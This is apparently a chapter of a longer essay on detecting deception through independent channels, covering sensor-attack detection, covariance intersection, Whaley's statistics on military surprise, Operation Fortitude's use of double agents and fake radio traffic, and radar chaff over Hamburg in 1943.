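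Detecting a deception takes fewer channels than recovering the truth. *Sensor Attack Detection Method for Encrypted State Observers* (2025) uses the weaker condition that the state can still be determined after any *k* sensors are removed, which means that an attack by *k* sensors can always be detected. With exact readings, *k* + 1 relevant channels are enough for detection, while recovery takes 2*k* + 1. The two road readings, at kilometres 40 and 46, show that something is wrong but not which sensor to believe.

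In the earlier river example, a majority vote would favour the deceiver, who controls three of the four channels. The commander can side with the railway clerk only by knowing that the enemy doesn't control the clerk's channel. Such knowledge can overcome the limit of one half, which is a reason to secure particular channels. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025) describes an algorithm for choosing which sensors to protect.

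*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) applies the same theory to safety systems for learned control of mobile networks. A state estimate may get worse gradually as an attack grows, but the safety guarantee that relies on it fails all at once.

The choice between separate and pooled processing depends on how many reports are false by the time somebody compares them. The theorem gives no way to recover the truth if one faulty program misreads every channel. But if each of four channels has its own program and the programs have unrelated faults, a single fault corrupts only one report, and the other three can correct it.

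### Double counting and covariance intersection

Circular reporting also occurs in sensor networks. Suppose two drones track the same ship, and each has an independent estimate of its position with a standard error of 1. They exchange estimates and average them, which correctly reduces the standard error to 0.71. If they then exchange the averages and combine them as though they were independent, the calculated standard error falls to 0.5, and after another exchange to 0.35, although neither drone has taken another measurement.

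According to *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026), the estimates of cooperating drones may share errors if the drones started from the same assumptions, observed the same things, used the same model of how a target moves or relayed one another's information. Graf writes in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) that the assumption of independent errors routinely fails in collective systems.

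Engineers have a cautious remedy called covariance intersection, which combines estimates without any knowledge of how their errors are related. For a single quantity, let the two estimates have variances (squared standard errors) *V*₁ and *V*₂, and let *V* be the variance of the result. The usual formula for independent estimates is:

1/*V* = 1/*V*₁ + 1/*V*₂

Covariance intersection uses this instead, with a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

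1/*V* = *w*/*V*₁ + (1 − *w*)/*V*₂

The weights add up to 1, so the variance the method gives for a single quantity is never below the smaller of the two estimates' variances. If both drones' estimates have a variance of 1, the combined estimate has a variance of 1 for any *w*, however often the drones exchange estimates.

Covariance intersection can still gain from sources with different strengths. Suppose one drone measures the ship's east–west position with a variance of 1 and its north–south position with a variance of 9, and the other drone has the reverse. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.8 in each direction. The usual formula would give 0.9, which is right only if the drones' errors are independent.

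According to *State Estimation* (2026), covariance intersection gives pessimistic results because it treats all the data as totally correlated and cannot use whatever independent information they contain. On the drones' first exchange, for instance, it would give a standard error of 1 when 0.71 was justified. Ajgl and Straka (2024), in *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion*, describe fusion with no knowledge of the correlation as a mature subject and fusion with partial knowledge as an active one.

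*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends that, where possible, machines exchange residuals instead of complete estimates. A residual contains mainly what is new in a measurement, so residuals from different machines are closer to independent. An intelligence service could similarly circulate original reports labeled with their sources, instead of assessments that already include other people's reports. The textbook also advises engineers to keep checking whether errors are as small as the system estimates. If they are persistently larger, the engineers have probably overlooked a correlation, a timing error or a fault in their noise model.

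Covariance intersection doesn't protect against a false source, because its guarantee assumes that each source states its own error correctly. For the readings at kilometres 40 and 46, equal weights give an estimate of kilometre 43 with a standard error of 1 kilometre, which is three standard errors from either reading. The residual, which is the difference between the readings, is more useful for detecting a false source. Its standard error is at most 2 kilometres, however the two errors are related, so a gap of 6 kilometres is at least three standard errors. A service can therefore treat a disagreement of that size as a warning even if it doesn't know how far its sources depend on one another.

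## Counts of past military deceptions

Most historical figures on how often targets have detected deception go back to one researcher. Whaley's *Stratagem* (1969) examined 168 battles from 16 wars between 1914 and 1968, checking in each whether the attacker used deception, whether the other side was surprised and whether there were any warnings beforehand.

### Whaley's 168 battles

The study has three groups of battles. The first contains 68 strategic operations, which Whaley believed to be nearly all those in the period that involved surprise, deception or both. The second contains 47 smaller battles that also involved surprise or deception. For contrast, Whaley added 53 battles with no specific evidence of either.

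Attackers used deception in 57 of the 68 strategic operations and achieved surprise in 50 of those 57, or 88%. They also achieved surprise in all 11 operations without deception. Whaley found that the victim had some warning in every case, and thought secrecy could be the main explanation for at most four of the 61 surprises.

If that is right, victims usually had information that pointed to the attack and failed to use it. But a historian looking back already knows which reports mattered, and Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor argued that only hindsight separates the true signals from the surrounding noise. Whaley tried to apply this explanation to the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, but came to believe that deception explained the surprise better. The disagreement affects how much a defender can expect to gain from adding another channel. If the confusion arises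 naturally, the new channel may add to it, but a deceiver has to make an effort to corrupt each new channel.

Honest, well-informed sources outside a deceiver's control can also lose credibility because attackers change their plans. Attackers are known to have postponed about 44% of the 162 operations in the study that had a planned date. False alerts preceded 17 of 102 attacks that achieved surprise (17%), but only 3 of 61 that did not (5%). In at least five of those 17 cases, some of the early warnings were correct when sent, but the attacker then postponed the operation. Such postponements damaged the reputations of Hans Oster, a German officer who leaked attack dates, and the Soviet spy Richard Sorge shortly before they sent their final, correct warnings.

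The casualty figures suggest that avoiding surprise greatly reduced a defender's losses relative to the attacker's. Excluding the most extreme battles, defenders who were both deceived and surprised lost an average of 6.3 men for every one the attacker lost. The ratio was 2.0 when there was surprise without deception and 1.1 when there was neither. It was 1.3 in the five battles where the attacker tried deception but failed to achieve surprise, though five battles are too few to prove much.

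### Deceptions that fit the target's beliefs

*Deception Maxims*, the CIA paper that named Jones's Lemma, analysed 232 engagements from 1914 to 1973. Attackers used deception in 131 of them and achieved surprise in 123 of those, or 94%. The paper also sorted the 131 by whether the deceiver's story matched what the target already believed.

| Deceiver's story | Surprise | No surprise | Share with surprise |
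|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the target's beliefs | 106 | 4 | 96% |
| Did not match them | 17 | 4 | 81% |

There were only eight failures. If the target's beliefs made no difference, we would expect about 1.3 of them to fall in the second row, which is too few for the usual chi-squared test to be reliable. We can instead use Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability of each possible division of the eight failures. Under the same assumption, four or more would fall in the second row about 2% of the time, so the difference is probably not due to chance.

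The result is fragile, however. If the researchers had counted just one of the four failures in the second row as a surprise, the probability would rise to about 8%. They also had to judge what each target had believed, and someone who knows that a deception worked may be more likely to conclude that the target was already inclined to believe it.

Even if the difference is real, stories that contradicted the target's beliefs still led to surprise four times out of five, so a target can't protect itself just by distrusting reports that confirm what it expected.

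The CIA's figures almost certainly come from the same research as Whaley's, so they don't independently support his findings. In 1979 Whaley drafted an enlarged database of 232 battles from 1914 to 1973, the same number and period as in the CIA paper. Ronald Sherwin's 1982 study of 93 strategic deceptions and John Van Vleet's 1985 study of tactical ones also used this database. Intelligence officers had seen Whaley's conclusions even earlier, when the CIA's journal summarised one of his papers to introduce an article by Davis and Grabo on deception and warning. A reader who found similar percentages in several of these sources might mistake them for independent confirmation, an error known as circular reporting. Whaley wrote in 2007 that nobody had really tried to replicate the original study.

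### Ten captured plans

In ten of Whaley's battles, the victim obtained detailed documents about the attacker's plans. In five of these, the attacker had planted false documents, such as the map at Alam el Halfa and the letters of Operation Mincemeat, which the British put on a corpse and floated ashore in Spain before the invasion of Sicily. In the other five, the attacker had accidentally lost genuine documents.

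By Whaley's count, the victims believed all five false plans but only one of the five genuine ones, the plan for Germany's summer offensive in Russia in 1942. The genuine plans they rejected included those for the German invasion of the Soviet Union.

They were therefore right about one plan in ten. Rejecting every captured plan would have made them right about five in ten, because they would have dismissed all the fakes along with the genuine warnings. Believing every plan would also have made them right about five in ten. Becoming more suspicious only exchanges one kind of mistake for the other unless the analyst can also tell genuine plans from fakes.

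The record may be poor partly because analysts judged the plans by how plausible they seemed. A forger writes what the target is likely to believe, while a genuine plan for a surprise attack describes something the target doesn't expect. A better test is to check another source for consequences of the plan that a forger could not have arranged, such as railway traffic towards the place it names.

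The ten cases probably exaggerate how bad the record was. Two of the four rejections, by Belgium and by France, concerned the same German offensive of May 1940. The ten also come only from battles that involved surprise or deception. A defender who captured a genuine plan, believed it and prepared would usually have avoided surprise, and Whaley would then have left the battle out unless the attacker had also used deception.

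Whaley found that deceivers almost always succeeded, even when their victims were skilled deceivers themselves. The British practised deception throughout the war, yet he estimated that they kept about 25 divisions in England for about 18 months to meet an invasion that Hitler had already abandoned.

Whaley thought advice to stay alert was useless without a method, and suggested one. Analysts who identified a dummy tank or airfield normally just removed it from their map of enemy forces. He proposed plotting the dummies on a separate map. A single dummy shows only that the enemy is hiding or exaggerating something, but the pattern of dummies may reveal an attack the enemy wants the defender to expect. Analysts could then check whether rumours and troop movements suggested the same attack.

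### How the cases got onto the list

Whaley's counts can't be used to estimate how much deception raises the chance of surprise, because a strategic operation qualified for his list only if it involved surprise or deception. Of the 68 operations listed, the 11 without deception therefore all achieved surprise, compared with 88% of those with deception, which makes deception look like a disadvantage. The 53 contrasting battles don't solve the problem, because Whaley chose them for having neither surprise nor deception.

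Whaley wrote that none of the three groups was a statistical sample, avoided significance tests, and warned against applying the percentages to other battles. The 47 tactical battles are a convenience sample, and he could not say how typical they were. The same caution applies to the exact test on the CIA's figures, which treats 131 collected cases as if chance alone had determined where the failures fell.

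The 88% success rate has a different weakness. Failed deceptions qualified for Whaley's list, but his search method would miss many of them. Only six of his cases had come to his attention already labelled as deceptions. About halfway through the research, he began looking closely for even faint hints of deception whenever a source reported surprise, which was a sensible way to find successful deceptions. Heuer points out that historians also pay more attention to successful deceptions than to operations without deception.

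Missing failures could inflate the success rate substantially. If Whaley found all the successful strategic deceptions but only a quarter of the failed ones, the full count would be 50 successes and 28 failures, a success rate of 64%. Nobody knows how many failures are missing. Some successes may be missing too, because he finished before the British and American governments began to open their files on wartime deception.

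Deceptions that did not lead to a battle are also hard to count. Whaley's rules favoured operations that opened a war, a campaign or a major battle. He made some exceptions, such as Hitler's pretence that he still meant to invade Britain. But Operation Cockade, the Allies' pretence in 1943 that they were about to invade western Europe, has no entry of its own. Whaley still credited it with tying down perhaps 30 of the nearly 50 German divisions in France and the Low Countries. Such a claim is hard to check because Germany would have kept many troops there anyway.

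Small counts can also produce patterns that mean nothing. Attackers achieved surprise in 12 of the 14 operations that began on a Friday, but in only 12 of the 25 that began on a Sunday. Whaley could not explain why Friday was so favorable. He had divided the same operations by weather, hour, weekday and many other factors, and so many comparisons are likely to produce a few striking differences by chance.

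In *Military Deception in Focus*, Skeffington drew a random sample of 40 historical battles to avoid selecting them for surprise or deception. The study estimated that 30 to 53% of military operations use deception, well below earlier estimates of more than 80%. Deception appears in 84% of the cases on Whaley's strategic list, but his rule for including cases was bound to make that share high.

The lower figure gives analysts a reason to start with less suspicion, but it can't directly replace *d* in the earlier Bayesian calculation. Skeffington's figure covers any use of deception, while *d* is the chance that, if the reported army doesn't exist, one deceiver is behind every report. An attacker who stages a feint may control very few of the target's channels.

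### Ruses and channels

Whaley counted how many kinds of ruse each deceiver used, such as feints, dummy installations, false radio traffic, planted rumours and press leaks. He also scored each surprise from 0 to 5, with one point for each thing the victim misjudged: whether an attack would come, when, where, in what strength and in what style. The table compares the count with the score for the battles that involved deception.

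| Kinds of ruse | Battles | No surprise | Surprise score of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 78 | 6% | 12% |
| 5 to 8 | 16 | 6% | 56% |

Deceivers who used more kinds of ruse misled their victims about more aspects of the attack, but they failed to achieve any surprise just as often as those who used fewer. The first result is consistent with the second half of Jones's Lemma, that deception becomes more believable as the deceiver controls more channels. It could also come from uneven historical records, because historians know about more of the ruses and more of the victim's mistakes in famous operations. Whaley admitted that in very many cases he knew only some of the ruses.

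Whaley's statistical tables can't be used to test the first half of the lemma, that deception is harder when the target has more channels, because they count the ways the attacker spread the story, not the channels through which the victim could have checked it. They also don't compare victims who processed their human and technical streams separately with victims who pooled them, so they can't show whether separate streams make deception detectable. In 2007 Whaley still listed a test of counterdeception techniques as future work, and thought it perhaps the most important use for the database.

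To show whether separate sources help defend against deception, a count would need to record, for each operation, which channels the deceiver did not control, who interpreted them, and whether anyone raised an alarm before the attack. It would also need the same information for operations without deception, because otherwise a service that always suspected deception would get a perfect score.

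## Operation Fortitude, channel by channel

Operation Fortitude, the deception that covered the Normandy landings of June 1944, left enough records to supply most of those details. The deceivers wrote histories of it, Allied troops captured German maps, and codebreakers read German messages about it at the time.

*The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (Masterman, 1972) is a report that J. C. Masterman wrote in 1945, after chairing the committee that decided what Britain's double agents told Germany. He wrote that by early 1944 nobody could hide that the Allies would land somewhere between the Cherbourg peninsula and Dunkirk, because the preparations were too large and the range of fighter aircraft ruled out most other places. The deceivers therefore had three limited aims. They wanted the Germans to expect the attack later than it would come and at the eastern end of that coast,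 around the Pas de Calais. After the landing, they wanted the Germans to believe that Normandy was only the first attack and that a heavier one would follow at Calais.

### A real army group and an invented one

The third aim required troops who had not yet landed. The real 21st Army Group would go to Normandy, so the deceivers invented a second army group, the First United States Army Group (FUSAG), placed it in south-east England and gave it a famous commander, General Patton. Once the 21st Army Group had gone to France, FUSAG would consist of one real army, the US Third, and one imaginary army, the British Fourth. About a month after the landing, the Third Army would have gone too, leaving FUSAG entirely imaginary. Most Allied forces were actually in the Midlands, the west and the south-west of England, but the deception placed most of them in Scotland, the east and the south-east.

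This was Fortitude South. Fortitude North used the imaginary Fourth Army, supposedly headquartered in Edinburgh, to threaten Norway and keep German troops there.

Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)* describes several offices that shared the work: a section in London that set the overall strategy, a staff at General Eisenhower's headquarters with separate officers for physical deception and controlled leaks, Masterman's Twenty Committee, and a branch of the security service MI5 that ran the agents. They all worked from one plan, so information that reached Germany by different routes could still have the same origin.

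In 1943 the deceivers tried to invent seven to ten divisions in Britain, but the Twenty Committee believed agents could do this only with matching radio traffic, and the army could not spare the men to transmit it. The false order of battle made real progress only the following winter, when signallers became available.

### Agents

Britain controlled the agent channel almost completely. According to *Operation Fortitude* (Tavares, 2001), a US Air Force staff college paper that draws on the main histories, every German agent in England was under British control by August 1940. The most important agent in 1944 was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard codenamed Garbo. Before the British took him on, he had spent nine months in Lisbon inventing reports from England with the help of a guidebook and a map. His network eventually included 27 invented sub-agents. The Germans also trusted Brutus, a Polish air force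 officer named Roman Garby-Czerniawski, who claimed to be a liaison officer at FUSAG's headquarters.

In late April, Garbo reported that two American divisions, the 6th Armored and the 28th, had moved to the Dover area. They were really in south Wales and Wiltshire. A few days later Brutus reported the same move, which looked to the Germans like confirmation from a second source.

The agents also supplied what looked like different kinds of evidence. Brutus described the uniform badges of imaginary divisions. An agent called Tate claimed to have met a railway clerk at Ashford in Kent, and sent Germany the timetable for moving FUSAG to its ports. Mullet, who had worked in insurance in Belgium, reported that the British government wanted his company's files on factories around Calais. Treasure, who spent weekends in Bristol, reported seeing hardly any troops in the south-west, although real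 troops were gathering there. A German analyst could have compared the transport, economic and military evidence and found that it agreed, even though it all came through the same channel.

The channel nearly failed. A German intelligence officer whom the British called Artist knew that Tricycle, one of their principal agents, was working for the British. Early in May the Germans tricked Artist into leaving Portugal and took him to Germany. The British had to close down Tricycle's case, and they could only hope that Artist's interrogators were interested mainly in his financial dealings. Masterman thought that delaying the invasion by a few months would probably have ended the whole system.

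Germany had some human sources that Britain did not control. One, Ostro, operated from the Iberian peninsula and claimed to have agents in England, but he made up his reports from rumour and guesswork. The Twenty Committee wanted to eliminate him because he might name Normandy by luck, but it never managed to. Another, Karl Heinz Kraemer in Stockholm, reported after the landing that a second attack was coming, much as Garbo did.

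Ostro and Kraemer were both outside British control, but neither could find out whether FUSAG existed. Ostro had no one in England to look, and Tavares traces Kraemer's conclusion to friends in the Swedish military, who could not count divisions in Kent either.

### Radio interception

The deceivers controlled only part of what German listeners heard, because real Allied units in Britain also used their radios. An American signal battalion and a British signal group produced the false traffic, according to Ricklefs's *Fortitude South*. Many of the operators lacked the training to imitate a real headquarters, so they recorded genuine exercises on magnetic wire and wrote scripts from them. FUSAG's first messages went out on 24 April. Elsewhere, when a real unit was ready to leave for the south coast, it stopped transmitting and a small team kept transmitting in its place.

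German interception was skilled and productive. The US War Department's *Critical Analysis of German Operational Intelligence* (1946) estimated that it supplied about 60% of all German intelligence in the West. General Albert Praun, Germany's chief of army signals from 1944, wrote after the war in *German Radio Intelligence* that his service had identified, while they were still in Britain, about 95% of the units that later landed in Normandy.

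Praun offered this figure as evidence that the high command could have calculated Allied strength correctly. But it counts only the real units on the German list, so a list of every real division and forty imaginary ones would score 100%. Praun also wrote that his service recognised no radio deception before the landing, so it could not have removed any imaginary divisions it had heard.

The Germans probably did not hear part of the false radio traffic. Fortitude North relied heavily on transmissions from Scotland, but the radio reconnaissance units of the German army in Norway had moved to Finland to listen to the Russians. The Germans may still have heard some of the traffic, because by 1942 a fixed station at Bergen was covering Great Britain. Germany nevertheless kept about 250,000 troops in Norway. General Jodl, the operations chief of the armed forces high command, said after the war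 that 150,000 of them were insurance against an Allied attack. But Hitler would have kept troops there anyway, as the discussion of silent channels explained, so the garrison is poor evidence that the deception worked.

### Air reconnaissance

Air reconnaissance was the channel most capable of exposing FUSAG. The deceivers could not control where a German aircraft flew or what its crew noticed, and the real camps in Devon and Dorset were too large to hide. The War Department's study concluded that the Allied preparations could hardly have escaped observation from the air. But Allied fighters kept German aircraft away, and the study found that practically no German air reconnaissance of England took place before the landing.

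The deceivers prepared for the few flights that might get through. They set out dummy tanks, oil depots and landing craft, made vehicle tracks, and used lights at night to imitate airfields. According to Ricklefs, German pilots discovered and avoided virtually all of the fake airfields.

This did not discredit the rest of the story. One reason may be that a country with many real airfields has good reason to build fake ones to draw bombs, so finding one is weak evidence of whether there is an army nearby. The separate map of dummies that Whaley proposed would have helped only if someone had noticed where they clustered and asked why. Faults in the dummies also mattered less because so few aircraft came to look. For Fortitude North, the planners decided that elaborate visual deception was unnecessary.

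### Diplomats, neutral observers and prisoners

London was full of foreign diplomats, some of whom might have passed on accurate gossip. The British dealt with this channel mainly by banning diplomats' privileged mail and coded telegrams in the spring of 1944. The Foreign Office objected, fearing that other governments would retaliate, but Eisenhower argued that even the friendliest diplomat might let something slip.

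The deceivers staged events for neutral observers to see. At the end of May they sent an actor who looked like General Montgomery to Gibraltar, where they knew the Spanish watched the airfield, to suggest that the invasion was not imminent. Allied diplomats opened negotiations with Sweden about using its territory to support the threat to Norway. Today I Found Out's *The Bizarre Story of the Massive Fake Army That Defeated the Nazis* reports that agents also made a show of inspecting Swedish railways and ports, and that news of the talks reached Berlin.

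Before June, Allied prisoners were of little use to Germany because most of those captured recently came from the Italian front and knew little about the forces in Britain. The Allies, however, made good use of a German prisoner, General Hans Kramer, who had been captured in North Africa. When he fell ill, they sent him home through Sweden. On the way to London, they drove him through the real invasion force and told him that Dover was just over the hill. Kramer could then honestly report seeing a large army near Dover, although it was actually elsewhere.

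After the landing, the Germans took many prisoners who gave accurate information, and this helped the deceivers too. The agents had reported correctly on the real divisions going to France. Prisoners from those divisions confirmed the reports, and Masterman wrote that the Germans then gave equal belief to the agents' reports about troops still in England. Checking one channel against another was sound practice, but the Germans could check only the reports that the deceivers had made true for that purpose, because no prisoner could come from a division that did not exist.

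### How the German army counted the divisions

Fremde Heere West ("Foreign Armies West"), the German army's intelligence branch for the western Allies, was responsible for combining all this. According to the War Department's study, it never had more than about 100 people and answered to both the army's general staff and the armed forces high command. Separate sections covered the British, American and French armies, an arrangement the study describes as ill-suited to forming a coherent picture of one joint invasion force.

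*Allied Deception Prior to D Day* (Osprey Publishing, 2019), an extract from an atlas by the military historian Steven Zaloga, gives the branch's last estimate before the landing. On 31 May the branch counted 79 Allied divisions in Britain (56 infantry, 15 armoured and 8 airborne). Zaloga puts the true number at about 38. The branch had correctly located about 27 of these and added more than 40 that did not exist.

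Other histories give different totals.

| Date in 1944 | German estimate | Actual divisions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 55 | 37 | Tavares |
| May | 79 | 52 | Tavares |
| 31 May | 79 | about 38 | Osprey Publishing |
| Around the landing | up to 90 | 44 | Tavares |

The sources agree that the German estimate for May was 79 divisions, but they disagree on the true number. New American and Canadian divisions kept arriving, and the authorities Tavares cites probably did not all count the same things. Masterman's figure for the day of the landing is about 50. On Zaloga's figures, about half the divisions on the German list were imaginary. The German estimate was therefore one and a half to two times the true number.

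The overestimate was already 18 divisions in January, well before FUSAG's radios came on the air, which suggests that the radio traffic didn't start it. Deception could still have been the cause, because agents had been building up the false order of battle for some time.

Zaloga notes that Fremde Heere West had no reliable technical means of checking its assessment. It also received reports that nobody had examined properly. The Abwehr, German military intelligence, collected the agents' messages. The historian David Kenyon, quoted by Coldspur, says its outstations passed on any promising snippet to show that they were earning their salaries. Masterman found that the Germans often forwarded agents' reports without grading them.

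### What decrypted messages told the deceivers

The Germans believed the Enigma cipher machine kept their radio messages secure. The British were reading many of the messages, so they could see which stories Berlin accepted and which agents it trusted. In January 1944, for example, the British had doubts about using Brutus until secret sources showed that the Germans did not suspect him. They also watched what questions the Germans asked each agent and how much they paid.

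Decrypts helped the Allied deception planners choose what to tell the Germans. When decrypts showed that the Germans already believed in a British army in Scotland with an American corps attached, Garbo's network reported such a force. If the Germans doubted a report, the agent could disown it and blame a sub-agent.

When German officers discussed a discrepancy between channels by radio, the deceivers might read the discussion and supply an explanation. This is a serious problem for a defender who compares channels, because a discrepancy is useful only if it lasts long enough for somebody to investigate.

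Messages sent by Germany's allies after the landing were also revealing. On 9 June the Japanese military attaché in Berlin told Tokyo that a separate army group on England's south-east coast would probably land around Calais and Dunkirk. Diplomatic Courier's *Book Review Double Cross the True Story of the D Day Spies* adds that American codebreakers were reading the telegrams of the Japanese ambassador, in whom Hitler confided. Japan's attaché in Stockholm did not report until 25 October that FUSAG had broken up.

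The deceivers could also learn from what the Germans did not ask. The Germans sent the deceivers' agents no detailed questions about the artificial harbours or fuel pipelines that the Allies were preparing, which suggested that German intelligence knew little or nothing about them. This inference was sound, because a service that had heard of a floating harbour would almost certainly have asked its best agents about it.

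### Which channel supplied the false army

Between 1945 and 1948, Roger Hesketh, the officer responsible for controlled leaks at Eisenhower's headquarters, wrote *Fortitude*, a history of the operation that was not published until 2000. It covers four German sources: air reconnaissance, radio interception, diplomats in London and agents. Tavares, relying on Hesketh, calls the double agents the best and most reliable means of getting the story to Germany. Michael Howard, who wrote the British official history of wartime deception, supports the stronger claim that the German picture of the invasion armies was "almost entirely due" to Garbo, Brutus and their associates.

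Captured documents support the same conclusion. A German map of Allied forces for 15 May, which the Allies found in Italy, showed the false order of battle, and Masterman attributed this largely to the agents' reports. A booklet for German field commanders contained coloured drawings of imaginary divisions' badges, a detail that agents could report but radio direction-finding could not detect.

Hesketh and Masterman had both helped to run the agents, so neither is a neutral witness. Masterman at least refused to rank the channels, and called it idle to ask whether the agents supported the false radio traffic or the traffic supported the agents. The agents and the traffic may also have served different purposes. An army group of 150,000 men that never used its radios would have made any competent listener suspicious. False traffic could prevent that suspicion without giving the Germans any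 fact they later marked on a map, so a historian who traced each map entry to its source would give the radio operators no credit. Dummies could have prevented similar suspicion about aerial photographs, but so few reconnaissance aircraft flew over that there was much less suspicion to prevent.

Hesketh ended by expressing astonishment that the men in charge of Germany could have been "so fatally misled on such slender evidence". He thought strategic deception works well where the enemy can seldom see for himself, because people exaggerate unknown dangers and accept what little information they get.

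### How much difference Fortitude made

The strongest evidence that the deception affected the battle comes from a few days in June. Around midnight on 8 June, Garbo sent a long message arguing that Normandy was a diversion. He claimed the Allies had had 75 divisions in Britain on the day of the landing, and pointed out that no FUSAG unit had taken part. The message had reached Hitler by the evening of 9 June, and by 7:30 the next morning he had cancelled an order sending the 1st SS Panzer Division to Normandy. According to Masterman, about seven German divisions that might have gone to the fighting stayed near Calais for a fortnight.

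Garbo's figure of 75 was close to Fremde Heere West's existing estimate of 79. The Germans may have found the agreement reassuring, but if their estimate came largely from Garbo and Brutus, the match was a result of circular reporting. On 11 June Berlin told its Madrid station that events had confirmed all the network's reports from the past week.

Tavares records that Kraemer and another agent in Stockholm warned of further landings at about the same time as Garbo's message. Tavares therefore goes too far in attributing the message's operational effect wholly to the trust Garbo had won. Jodl reportedly gave two reasons for keeping troops near Calais, the expected landing and the need to protect V-weapon launching sites, and only the first involved FUSAG.

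Mary Kathryn Barbier is the main critic of the traditional account. Her book on the deception (Barbier, 2007) criticises a persistent tendency to exaggerate its operational effect, which draws attention away from other military reasons for the German failure. HistoryNet summarises two of the arguments. Allied bombing had damaged the French transport network so badly that the German 15th Army, stationed around Calais, probably could not have reached Normandy in time anyway. The Germans had also expected an attack at Calais from the start, so the deception could at best reinforce what they already believed. The catalogue summary of a later edition, *D-Day deception* (2009), adds that the Allies could have succeeded without the deception.

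The point about existing beliefs has good support. *German Defense Measures, 1944*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, shows that by January the German high command already thought the main attack would probably cross the Channel at its narrowest point, and was beginning to expect several landings instead of one. The Allied landing at Anzio in Italy later that month strengthened the expectation of several landings, and in March the high command cancelled its plans for concentrating troops from other theatres against a single invasion. All this was before FUSAG sent its first radio message.

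However, some of those beliefs may have come from the deceivers. In January, the Germans feared other landings partly because of a report from agents in England that the Allies had far more seagoing landing ships, relative to small Channel craft, than the German navy had supposed. If Britain controlled every agent in the country, either the British sent that report or someone like Ostro made it up.

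German commanders would have thought Calais was the obvious target in April even without deception. By late June, with a large Allied army ashore in Normandy, they could go on expecting a second major landing only if they thought the Allies had enough troops left for one. Geography and prior expectation do not explain why they credited the Allies with forty extra divisions.

Praun wrote that soon after the landing, the head of radio intelligence in the West compared the units identified in Normandy with those previously identified in Britain. The officer concluded that too few remained for a second landing, but the operations staff of the high command disagreed. If accurate, this account supports the view that the false count caused the mistaken expectation of a second landing, because an officer working from a lower count drew the right conclusion.

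Praun was also a signals general writing after the war, and the claim makes his service look good. He adds that the army's western intelligence branch shared the officer's view, which is hard to reconcile with the branch's estimate of 79 divisions a few days before the landing. If the listeners had accepted FUSAG's radio traffic as genuine, their own list should have included many divisions that had not yet landed.

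Barbier's transport argument is harder to assess. Tavares reports that four German armoured or motorised divisions reached Normandy, so movement was possible, but this doesn't show how quickly the 15th Army could have followed. The evidence that Fortitude gave the Germans a false order of battle is much stronger than the evidence that the false order of battle decided the campaign.

### Separate services and a common source

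The German channels were separate in most of the ways an intelligence service can arrange. The Abwehr ran the agents, army signallers intercepted the radio traffic, and the air force flew the reconnaissance. Each had its own staff, and Ricklefs describes the agencies as competitors with few checks on one another.

This separation did preserve some dissent. The navy's western command distrusted agents' reports of shipping in south-east England and correctly judged that most of it lay around Portsmouth or just to the west. Its assessments of 26 April and 2 May allowed for a landing anywhere from the Somme to the Cotentin peninsula, a stretch that includes Normandy. Air force analysts noticed that the Allies were bombing bridges over the Seine and the Loire, as they would if they wanted to isolate Normandy. Neither view had much influence in Berlin or on the German commander in the West.

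Comparing the sources more carefully might have led the Germans to consider those views, but they concerned where the landing would come. Ships at Portsmouth did not show that the camps in Kent were empty. A German officer could have accepted everything the navy said, expected the first attack in Normandy, and still kept the 15th Army at Calais to meet FUSAG.

Separation may have helped the deceivers in one respect. Garbo's message of 8 June took just over two hours to transmit. British agents in occupied Europe were told to stay on the air for less than five minutes so that direction-finding teams could not locate them. The German radio police who hunted those agents would have recognized that a two-hour transmission from wartime England was suspicious. Garbo's controllers in Madrid, whose careers depended on him, recommended him for the Iron Cross. An analyst who had both the message and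 the radio police's knowledge of clandestine radio would have had reason to ask who was allowing Garbo to transmit.

Germany had separate collection and a good deal of separate processing, but Allied deceivers controlled all its agents in Britain, and its technical channels were too weak to contradict the agents' reports. The intercept service heard traffic that the same deceivers had written to match those reports. Photographs could have provided an outside check, but the German air force could not get enough of them. Regular flights over Kent might well have exposed the invented army, since German pilots easily saw through the fake airfields.

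## Decoys against cameras, radar and satellites

The deceivers behind Fortitude had to keep agents, radio traffic and dummies consistent with one another. Many decoys need to fool only one kind of sensor, sometimes for just a few minutes. For these decoys, we can usually work out what the sensor measured, what the decoy failed to copy, and whether the defender had another way to check.

### Chaff over Hamburg

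In 1943 the German air defences used radar to direct fighters, guns and searchlights at night. A radar sends out radio pulses and measures each echo's direction and return time. A strip of foil half as long as the radar's wavelength gives a strong echo for its size, so a bundle of strips can look like an aircraft. The ground-based Würzburg radar used a wavelength of 53.5 centimetres, and the Lichtenstein radar in night fighters used 61 centimetres. These wavelengths were close enough for strips of about 27 centimetres to work against both.

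O'Dell's *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute* describes the first large use of this foil, now called chaff. Early on 25 July 1943, 746 British bombers on their way to Hamburg began dropping 92 million strips. The echoes resembled a force of 11,000 bombers. The British lost 1.5% of their bombers, compared with 7.2% in a raid on Hamburg in similar weather a year earlier.

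Foil chaff copied little more than the strength of an aircraft's echo near one wavelength. *Control of Aircraft Through Window and Jamming*, a chapter of a US Navy radar manual, notes that chaff has no motion of its own and that a cloud works best about three to five minutes after its release. One kind of chaff also cannot hide an aircraft from two radars on radically different frequencies, so the manual advised controllers to turn a second radar, on a very different frequency, towards any suspicious cloud. A radar with a narrower beam also helps, because the attacker then needs more chaff to fill the sky with echoes.

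More radars of the same type would not have helped. *RCM (also known ECM) versus Wurzburg (Würzburg)*, a transcription of articles from a wartime American radar magazine, reports that about six Würzburgs normally tracked an Allied bomber group at the same time, and 12 or 14 could over the target. They all used nearly the same wavelength, so the same foil confused them.

According to *Düppel considerations*, the Germans had known about foil and tested its properties since 1941. But the results of tests in 1942 so alarmed Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, that he forbade further experiments, even on countermeasures, in case the secret reached Britain. The British had also delayed using foil for fear that Germany would copy the idea, but they modified their own radars before they used it.

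### How the German defences recovered

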